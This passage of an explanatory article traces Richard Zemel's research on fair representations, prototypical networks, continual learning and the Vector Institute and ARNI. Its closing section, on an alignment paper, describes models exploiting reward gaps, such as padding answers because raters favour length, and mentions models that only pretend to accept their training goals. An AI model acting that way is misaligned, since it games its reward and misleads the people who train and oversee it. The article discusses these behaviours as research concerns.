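Matching averages can leave a lot of information about group membership in the representation. Suppose half of one group has probability 1 of belonging to a prototype and the other half has probability 0, while everyone in the other group has probability 0.5. The averages match, so the penalty L_z is zero, but each person's probability reveals their group. A company that accepted only people above 0.7 would take half of the first group and nobody from the second.

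Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, including Zemel, pointed out this weakness in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) and argued that assigning people to clusters also limits what a representation can express. They replaced the prototypes with the continuous codes of a variational autoencoder and added a penalty that compares the whole distribution of codes in each group. On the Adult data, the 2013 method still had the best balance of accuracy and discrimination, but a strong classifier could recover the protected attribute from its representation, and the new method hid that attribute better.

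They also used the method to hide the direction of the light in photographs of 38 faces. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the direction fell from 96% to 57%, still well above the 20% expected by chance, and accuracy at recognising the person rose from 78% to 85%. Hiding the light's direction helped because it has nothing to do with identity. Gender and income are correlated in the Adult data, so hiding gender makes predictions of income less accurate.

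Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this cost. The basic argument is short. Suppose a classifier approves the same share r of both groups, but the shares who truly qualify are b₁ and b₂. It must be wrong about at least |r − b₁| of the first group and |r − b₂| of the second, so

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |b₁ − b₂|

By Ravishankar and colleagues' counts, about 31% of men and roughly 10% of women in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. If a classifier approves men and women at the same rate, its error rates for the two groups must therefore add up to at least about 20 percentage points.

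Whether this is a defect depends on the labels. Errors hurt lenders and borrowers if the labels record who repaid a loan, but some disagreement with the labels is intended if they record whom a biased official approved. Zemel said in 2018 that a system should be accurate on historical data, "but not completely", and that "a challenge is to define what it means to be fair". The 2013 paper had already listed a framework without equal rates or quotas as an open problem.

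In their lecture *Approaches to Fair Classification*, Pitassi and Zemel (2019) called statistical parity a coarse measure that isn't about individuals and may greatly reduce accuracy. They presented equal opportunity as an alternative. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, had proposed it with two other researchers in 2016. It allows approval rates to differ between groups but requires qualified people in both groups to have the same chance of approval. A perfect classifier always satisfies equal opportunity, but it violates parity when the groups have different proportions of qualified people.

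*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) allowed a choice of fairness definition. One network produces the representation, a second uses it to make useful predictions, and a third, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute. Training adjusts the first network to improve the second's predictions and worsen the adversary's. An adversary that receives only the representation encourages equal rates of positive predictions across groups, while one that also receives the true label encourages equal error rates. According to the lecture, the group had first used an adversary for the 2013 paper too, but training was unstable and prototypes were simpler to optimise.

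*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, a 2019 paper from the same research group, dealt with subgroups, because equal rates for women and for older people don't guarantee equal rates for older women. The method keeps information about each protected attribute in a separate part of the representation, so a user can remove any combination of attributes after training. Zemel had asked for this kind of control in 2018.

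It is less clear how well such representations serve new tasks. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) object in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that many recent papers test a representation mainly on the task used to train it, which favors methods that keep only the features needed for that task. The 2013 age experiment did test a new task, but only one.

Ravishankar and colleagues point out that a fair decision can still lead to an unfair outcome, for instance if a housing agency gives out vouchers equally but landlords turn minority tenants away. In one simulation based on the Adult data, the 2013 method left a gap of 12 points in the final outcome, while their method, which adjusts the decision to compensate, left a gap of 7. Some would call that adjustment fair and others preferential treatment, the same dispute that the 2012 paper left to whoever sets the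 distance.

Zemel's recent work on fairness concerns language models, where there may be no fixed list of attributes to protect and no single decision to check. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2025), he and colleagues in computer science and law argue that common bias tests don't match what anti-discrimination rules are meant to prevent, so a model can pass the tests and still discriminate in use. Another 2025 project developed a fairness reward model. A language model reasons through a case several times, the reward model scores each line of reasoning for bias, and the biased ones count for less in the final decision. Because a language model labelled the training examples, the scores are only as good as the labelling model's judgement of what counts as biased.

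### Recognising new classes from a few examples

Prototypes proved useful for few-shot learning, in which a model learns to recognise a new class from only a few labelled examples. Retraining a large network on five photographs of a new animal usually fails, because the network fits accidental details of those photographs. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), Snell, Swersky and Zemel instead left the network unchanged for new classes and applied a simple rule to its output.

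The network turns each image into a point. For each new class, the program averages the points of the labelled examples, and this average is the prototype. It then compares a new image with each prototype:

P(class k | x) = e^(−d(f(x), c_k)) / Σ_j e^(−d(f(x), c_j))

Here f(x) is the image's point, c_k is the prototype of class k, and d is the squared distance. The formula is the same as in 2013, but the prototypes are now simple averages instead of values learned in training.

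Suppose two examples of cats land at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and two of dogs at (3, 1) and (5, −1). The prototypes are (0, 0) and (4, 0). A new image at (1, 0) has a squared distance of 1 from the cats and 9 from the dogs, so the probability that it shows a cat is

e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−9)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−8)) ≈ 0.9997

An image at (1, 100) gets the same probability, because the extra distance is equal for both classes and cancels out. The rule only compares the two classes with each other, so it can't identify an image that belongs to neither.

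Each round of training, called an episode, imitates the test. The program picks some classes at random, builds a prototype of each from a few examples, and adjusts the network to classify other examples correctly. Zemel and his coauthors justified averaging with the known result that the mean of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. The same isn't true of cosine distance, which compares only the angles between points and was the usual choice at the time.

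They used two main benchmarks. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and miniImageNet has 100 classes of small colour photographs, of which they kept 20 for testing. These were the results in 2017:

| Method | Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example | miniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example | miniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching networks | 93.8% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
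| Meta-learner LSTM | – | 43.4% | 60.6% |
| Prototypical networks | 96.0% | 49.4% | 68.2% |

Matching networks compare a new image with each labelled example separately, and the meta-learner is a network that learns how to update another network. With one example per class there is nothing to average, so prototypical networks are the same model as basic matching networks. The gain of about six points in the middle column must therefore come from the training choices rather than the prototypes. The paper's comparisons suggest that two of these choices were responsible, using squared distance and training on episodes with more classes than the test.

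The method also works without example images if each class has a description, which a second network turns into a prototype. On photographs of birds, this approach beat the previous best accuracy of 50.4% at choosing among 50 unseen species. Ren, Triantafillou, Snell, Swersky, Zemel and colleagues then used unlabelled images to refine the prototypes in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018).

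By 2022, researchers had surpassed the 2017 figures. Starting from a large network pre-trained on unlabelled images, they passed 90% accuracy on miniImageNet with one example per class, while still classifying by distance to prototypes. Most of the progress came from better representations. General-purpose models have since taken over much of the field. A user can put a few examples in the prompt, or just describe the task, without training the model further. Prototypes remain useful when someone wants a classifier that takes little compute, runs on top of an existing network and can add classes without retraining that network.

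### Graphs and peer review

Zemel also worked on neural networks for data without a fixed layout, such as molecules, which can be treated as graphs with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. In 2015 Yujia Li, Daniel Tarlow, Marc Brockschmidt and Zemel introduced gated graph neural networks. Each node in these networks has its own list of numbers. At each step, a node adds up messages from its neighbours, and a learned gate determines how much of its old state to replace. After several steps, each node's numbers reflect a wider part of the graph. An earlier design had to repeat the steps until the numbers settled, which restricted what it could learn. The new one ran for a fixed number of steps. The researchers tested it on small reasoning puzzles and on describing the data structures in a computer program's memory. According to CAIAC, this message-passing approach has been used in drug discovery,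 health and social networks.

In 2010, Charlin and Zemel built the first version of the Toronto Paper Matching System for NeurIPS. The system suggests reviewers for conference submissions by comparing texts, and it also lets reviewers rate their expertise on some submissions, which helps it predict the missing ratings. Choosing the best reviewer for each paper separately would overload a few well-known people, so a final step looks for the assignment with the highest total score that gives each paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers.

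## From the Vector Institute to Columbia and ARNI

In July 2016 Brendan Frey, a Toronto professor and founder of the company Deep Genomics, told a gathering of bankers and executives that one of his doctoral students had just joined Google for a million dollars a year, half in cash and half in stock. Toronto had trained many of the leading researchers in neural networks, but it was losing them to American companies. It had no AI institute, although Montreal and Edmonton already did.

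Hinton and his colleagues had tried to start an institute before but found no interest, according to *The Vector Institute at five* (Balakrishnan, 2022). In 2016 they tried again, meeting every week across the hall from Hinton's office. Seven of the founders were researchers: Hinton, Zemel, Frey, Raquel Urtasun, Sanja Fidler, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud. The entrepreneur Tomi Poutanen won over Ed Clark, a former head of TD Bank, who telephoned chief executives and told them to sponsor the institute. Another entrepreneur, Jordan Jacobs, presented the plan to the Ontario government.

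Vector opened on 30 March 2017 with money from three sources, listed in Canadian dollars in the Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017). Ontario committed $50 million. More than 30 companies promised over $80 million across ten years, and eleven of them, including Google and NVIDIA, pledged $5 million each. Federal money from the national AI strategy came through CIFAR. No Canadian company was likely to match Google's salaries for a whole team, but several companies together could fund an institute where researchers chose their own problems and also advised the sponsors. Vector aimed to produce more graduates in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, than any other institution in the world.

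As research director, Zemel called building a team his top priority. In October 2017 the Vector Institute announced ten new faculty members, doubling its faculty. They included Jimmy Ba, who had helped develop Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who used machine learning to predict what intensive-care patients would need. Vector's annual revenue rose from $14.9 million at the start to almost $33.8 million in the year to March 2021, shortly before Zemel's term ended. By 2022 it had more than 1,000 graphics processors for its researchers and sponsors. It counted over 600 people in its research community, compared with the figure of about 400 it had expected at its launch.

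Zemel's industrial research chair began on 1 August 2018, for a renewable five-year term. Google, whose salaries had helped prompt the Vector Institute's founding, sponsored both the chair and the institute, where Zemel was research director. According to the University of Toronto, such chairs give students experience of research problems from industry.

### Who stayed and who left

Clark expected Vector to win as often as it lost when it competed with Stanford or Harvard for a researcher. It recruited Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist and computer scientist, from Harvard. Aidan Gomez came back from Oxford and built the language-model company Cohere in Toronto. Urtasun persuaded Uber to put her self-driving laboratory next to the institute. The federal government credited the first phase of the national strategy, which covered all three institutes, with bringing more than 50 international researchers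 to Canada.

Zemel's own departure in 2021 is evidence against Vector's success in keeping researchers in Canada. He went to an American university, though the founders had worried mainly about American companies, and he also began working part-time for Amazon. He didn't discuss his reasons in his 2023 interview with Columbia Engineering. Two of his former students, Mengye Ren and Jake Snell, also took posts in the United States. These few cases aren't enough to show whether Vector slowed the losses, because that depends on how many graduates would have left without it. The institute continued under Graham Taylor, who was first interim director and then permanent director. The University of Guelph, where Taylor is a professor, reports that the federal government renewed the national strategy in 2022.

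Some critics objected to who benefited from the research. Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer unrelated to Geoffrey Hinton, called Vector "a Canadian-funded skunkworks" for foreign technology companies and found that it had done nothing for commercialisation. Vector replied that sponsors get no rights to its inventions and that it had never had agreements with many of the companies he named. Clark himself told Balakrishnan that Canadian companies were "not there yet" in their use of AI.

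Most of the funders stayed. Ontario cut a five-year allotment of $30 million to $10 million in 2019, but its total commitment had reached $60 million by 2022. These figures are consistent if the $30 million was separate from the $50 million at the launch. In 2022, 24 of the 26 paying sponsors who could renew did so. The commercial results have also improved since then. In October 2026 *The Logic*, the business newspaper that published Balakrishnan's article, reported that Cohere's valuation had reached $35.7 billion and that Ottawa would invest up to $1.6 billion in it. Cohere is the kind of company the founders hoped to keep, though one large company doesn't resolve the complaint about patents.

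### An institute for brains and machines

On 4 May 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $20 million to establish ARNI. Zemel leads it with four other principal investigators: Columbia computer scientists Kathleen McKeown and Christos Papadimitriou; Columbia statistician and neuroscientist Liam Paninski; and Xaq Pitkow, a computational neuroscientist then at Baylor College of Medicine. Columbia Engineering's *Team Led by Columbia University Wins $20M NSF Grant* (2023) lists Harvard, Princeton, Mila and Tuskegee University among the partners, and Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta among the companies involved. The Department of Defense shares the cost.

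ARNI brings machine learning researchers together with people who study brains, as Vector had brought them together with companies. Currin writes in *Engineering x Intelligence* that every project has one lead investigator who specialises in natural intelligence and another who specialises in artificial intelligence. Zemel expects the two fields to help each other. Machine learning methods can find structure in recordings of neurons, and a model that works well in a computer is also a hypothesis about the brain. Brains are evidence that a system can learn from little data while using little energy.

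ARNI spent $1.5 million on 15 projects in its first year, about $100,000 each. One group built a simulated rodent with a brain-inspired controller, because AI systems of the time were poor at running and navigation, which animals do easily. Another combined recordings from a rodent's brain with a 3D reconstruction of its surroundings, to model how two animals interpret each other's intentions. Other groups worked on language models whose connections change by biologically plausible rules, and on descriptions of paintings and dance for people with impaired vision. Another project decoded which experiences an animal's brain replays during sleep, to compare them with what a computer should replay to avoid forgetting.

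When an interviewer asked Zemel what he had told Congress at an NSF event on 19 September 2023, he answered, "Keep giving us money, please." By August 2025 the government had committed $11.9 million to ARNI, according to *AI Institute for Artificial and Natural Intelligence*, a page on the federal award tracker HigherGov. That was about 60% of the award after 26 of its 60 months, so the funding was not behind schedule. The remaining $8.1 million of the award, which runs to 31 May 2028, still depended on later decisions. NSF has also expanded the programme from 25 institutes in 2023 to 29 now, according to AIVO, the organisation that links them.

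Zemel hoped that within five years ARNI would have brain-inspired algorithms that generalise better than current ones from less data. Three ARNI-funded papers he wrote with colleagues in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the progress. They address how a system can keep learning without losing what it already knows, a problem called continual learning that is a chief focus of the institute.

### When rehearsal causes forgetting

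Training a network on new material can destroy its earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which mixes some stored old examples into the new training. Replay usually works, and neuroscientists have strong evidence that brains do something similar when they consolidate memories. But *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can also make forgetting worse. Zemel, Pitassi, Ren and the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias were among the coauthors.

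They studied a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each task has too few examples to determine all the weights, so training makes the smallest change that fits the current examples. One set of weights fits every task perfectly, so learning a new task does not require forgetting earlier ones.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the model has three weights, all starting at 0, and the correct weights are (0, 2, 0). The first task has two examples:

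- A = (1, 0, 0), with the answer 0
- B = (1, 1, 1), with the answer 2

The smallest change that fits both gives the weights (0, 1, 1). The second task has one example, C = (0, 1, 0), with the answer 2. Training on C alone gives (0, 2, 1). The model still gets A right, but its answer for B is now 3, an error of 1.

If training replays B along with C, the weights become (−½, 2, ½). B and C are now right, but the answer for A is −½. Replay has moved the error from B to A. The squared error has fallen from 1 to ¼, so replay helped in this case. But suppose there were 100 earlier tasks, with A in all of them and B in only one. Forgetting is the average squared error over the earlier tasks, so replaying B raises it from 1/100 to 1/4.

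Mahdaviyeh and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of tasks. In their construction, forgetting without replay shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate, while replaying one badly chosen example keeps it at a constant level.

That proof relies on a deliberately bad choice, but they also found pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. The reason is geometric. After the first task, some error remains in directions that its examples can't detect. In the simplest case there is one such direction for each task, and the two directions are at an angle θ. Training on the second task leaves a fraction cos θ of the error, and the first task's examples detect a fraction sin θ of that. Forgetting is therefore proportional to

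cos²θ sin²θ

which is largest at 45 degrees. Replay can widen the angle. If it goes from 10 to 20 degrees, forgetting more than triples, but if it goes from 60 to 70 degrees, forgetting falls. So the danger is greatest for tasks that are already similar. The authors proved that above 45 degrees replay does no harm on average, and that it never does harm if there was no forgetting to begin with.

Replaying a few examples also made small neural networks forget more on these artificial tasks, while replaying more examples made them forget less. The authors then used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When a network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped. When it learned 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two examples made forgetting worse, and replay began to help only with four or more. The authors suspect that 0 and 6 look so alike that a few examples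 misrepresent the difference between them.

Later work on language models is more favourable to replay. In a small experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying text the model generated itself eliminated forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the attempts that score well. If the model forgets how to solve a problem, it produces no correct attempts to strengthen. On one kind of number puzzle, replay raised final accuracy from 31.8% to 58.6%. These results are consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that harmful cases exist. The practical lesson is to check a small replay set before relying on it, especially when the tasks are similar.

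### Telling a model what to remember

Replay protects old knowledge while training changes a network's weights. Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and stores new information in a separate memory. In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) added a way to control what goes into that memory. Their example is a medical practice whose AI system reads old calls between nurses and patients. The doctors want the system to learn when a nurse called a doctor, but not the outdated dosing advice in the same calls.

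Their method, Generalized Neural Memory, builds on MemoryLLM, a language model with a memory. When MemoryLLM reads a document, it saves 256 lists of numbers from each of its layers and uses some of them when it answers questions later. Generalized Neural Memory reads an instruction together with the document, such as "learn only the facts about geography". Training rewards it for answering questions about those facts correctly and for leaving its other answers unchanged.

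For the main test, the researchers used 21,918 false statements, such as one placing Angola in Antarctica. Because the statements are false, a model that repeats one must have learned it from the document. The instructions named categories of facts that had not appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each of the three kinds, and a combined score that is low if any of these percentages is low.

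| Method | Facts to learn | Facts to ignore | Related facts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MemoryLLM | 81.8 | 19.2 | 75.2 | 38.7 |
| Documents in the prompt, with the same training | 79.1 | 51.5 | 80.1 | 67.3 |
| Written notes in the prompt | 70.0 | 84.7 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Generalized Neural Memory | 95.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 84.1 |

The related facts show whether a change spreads too far, for example whether the model also places Kenya in Antarctica. In the third method, a language model follows the instruction by writing a short note about each document, and the system keeps only the notes for later questions. Even without special training, this method was better than the new one at ignoring facts, but it learned fewer of the facts it should have.

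A second test, on users' preferences, measured how often each model picked the answer matching a preference it should have ignored. The rate was 6.1% for the new method and 10.5% for the trained model with documents in its prompt. The new method also stayed ahead on streams of more than 400 documents, and answering doesn't take more computation as documents accumulate. When the researchers trained the model only to read the memory and not to write to it, nearly all the improvement disappeared. The model had therefore learned to be selective in what it stored as well as in what it looked up.

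The result is promising, but the clinic in the example couldn't rely on it yet. The model failed to give the original answer for more than a fifth of the facts it should have ignored, which is too many if those facts are drug doses. The researchers also built both benchmarks themselves, since none existed, and compared only small models. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that real instructions may be vague or contradict each other.

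### Choosing the next problem

The third paper, *Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), is about the order in which a model sees its training examples. Schools teach easy material first, but models are usually trained on examples in random order, and attempts to improve on this have often failed. *Level Up* suggests that the usual measures of difficulty are at fault. A long question may seem hard to a person but be easy for a model.

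They measure difficulty with a series of models, ordered from weakest to strongest. A problem is "transitional" at a certain level if every model below that level fails it and every model from that level up solves it. With five models, a problem that only the top three solve is transitional at the third level. If the second model solves a problem and the third fails it, the researchers leave it out, because the second model may have solved it by chance. The curriculum trains a model first on the problems one level above it, then on those two levels above, and so on.

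For school mathematics, the series consisted of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, or of one model at successive stages of training. For chess, it was Maia-2, a single program that can imitate human players of different strengths. Training from easy to hard produced better results on the transitional problems than training in random order or from hard to easy. In chess, the gain over ordinary random training was 9.9% on game positions and 6.0% on puzzles, on test problems that the researchers had selected in the same way. A model usually improved most at the next level when it trained on problems from exactly that level.

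The advantage was smaller in other experiments. In one with the smallest language model, the curriculum only matched random training on the full dataset, and in some others its lead shrank as training went on. The method therefore seems most useful when training time is short. It also needs a series of models that can already solve the problems, although the researchers easily made one by giving a single model more and more worked examples in its prompt. The paper doesn't measure forgetting, so it is only indirectly relevant to continual learning.

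All three papers use ideas from the study of minds. Replay comes from research on memory, and the curriculum comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that children learn best from tasks slightly beyond their current ability. None of the papers yet provides the brain-inspired algorithm Zemel hoped for, which would clearly outperform standard methods with less data.

### Trust, data and alignment

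Zemel has mostly spoken in public about the limits of current systems. But in the University of Toronto's *Where is AI headed in 2018*, he predicted that using a digital assistant would become "like being friends with someone for many years", and that a phone might know more about its owner than anyone else. The 2026 memory paper addresses one problem with such an assistant, which is that its owner may not want it to remember everything.

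In September 2023 he told Columbia Engineering that many people trusted language models too much and assumed that a computer's answers must be true. He wanted systems to show more clearly what information they relied on and how confident they were. He also said that these models had already used most of the text on the internet, fresh data would soon run out, and further progress needed "a different paradigm".

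Progress since then has been fast, so a shortage of text did not stop it. Developers turned to other sources of improvement, especially reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts at problems. Zemel was right that more internet text would not be enough, and reinforcement learning on this scale is arguably a new paradigm. But he wanted systems that draw good conclusions from very little data and energy, as brains do, and today's models still start from enormous collections of text and then use even more computation.

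In a lecture at Columbia on 27 March 2026, Zemel said that "we are still in the early stages of understanding intelligence itself". Impressive new models don't refute this, because it is a claim about understanding. His main example, as Young (2026) reports in *What AI Still Doesn’t Know*, was that even keeping a model up to date with changing tax laws is hard. He said that making a system more adaptable can make it less stable, and that helping it remember new things can make it forget old ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* disputes this last trade-off, arguing that a large enough model can learn new material without forgetting if its training also includes past data.

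Zemel also co-wrote a paper about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It has 17 authors, so its argument can't be credited to him in particular. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*) compares training a language model to writing a contract. The developer specifies a reward for good answers, but the reward, like a contract, can't cover every situation, and the model may exploit the gaps. For example, if people tend to rate longer answers as more helpful, the model learns to write at length whether or not that helps.

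Human contracts have gaps too, and societies manage them with norms, economic institutions and law. The authors look for an equivalent of each in AI. A model that took account of local norms wouldn't suggest a bar to someone where alcohol is banned. Welfare economics has formulas for combining different groups' preferences so that the majority's don't always win. The legal equivalent could be giving a model written principles for criticising its own answers, or having two models argue a case before a human judge. Since some gaps will always remain, the authors want the people affected to help decide what models should aim for. Zemel and his colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2012, when they left the choice of how to measure similarity between people to regulators and public debate.

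The comparison explains well why better reward formulas can't solve the whole problem. It is less helpful about what to do instead, and Stańczak and colleagues deliberately leave out the technical details. Norms and laws work partly because people fear disapproval and punishment, and it isn't clear what would play that role for a model. Stańczak and colleagues mention models that only pretend to accept their training goals. Wider participation could produce better goals, but it wouldn't make such a model adopt them.
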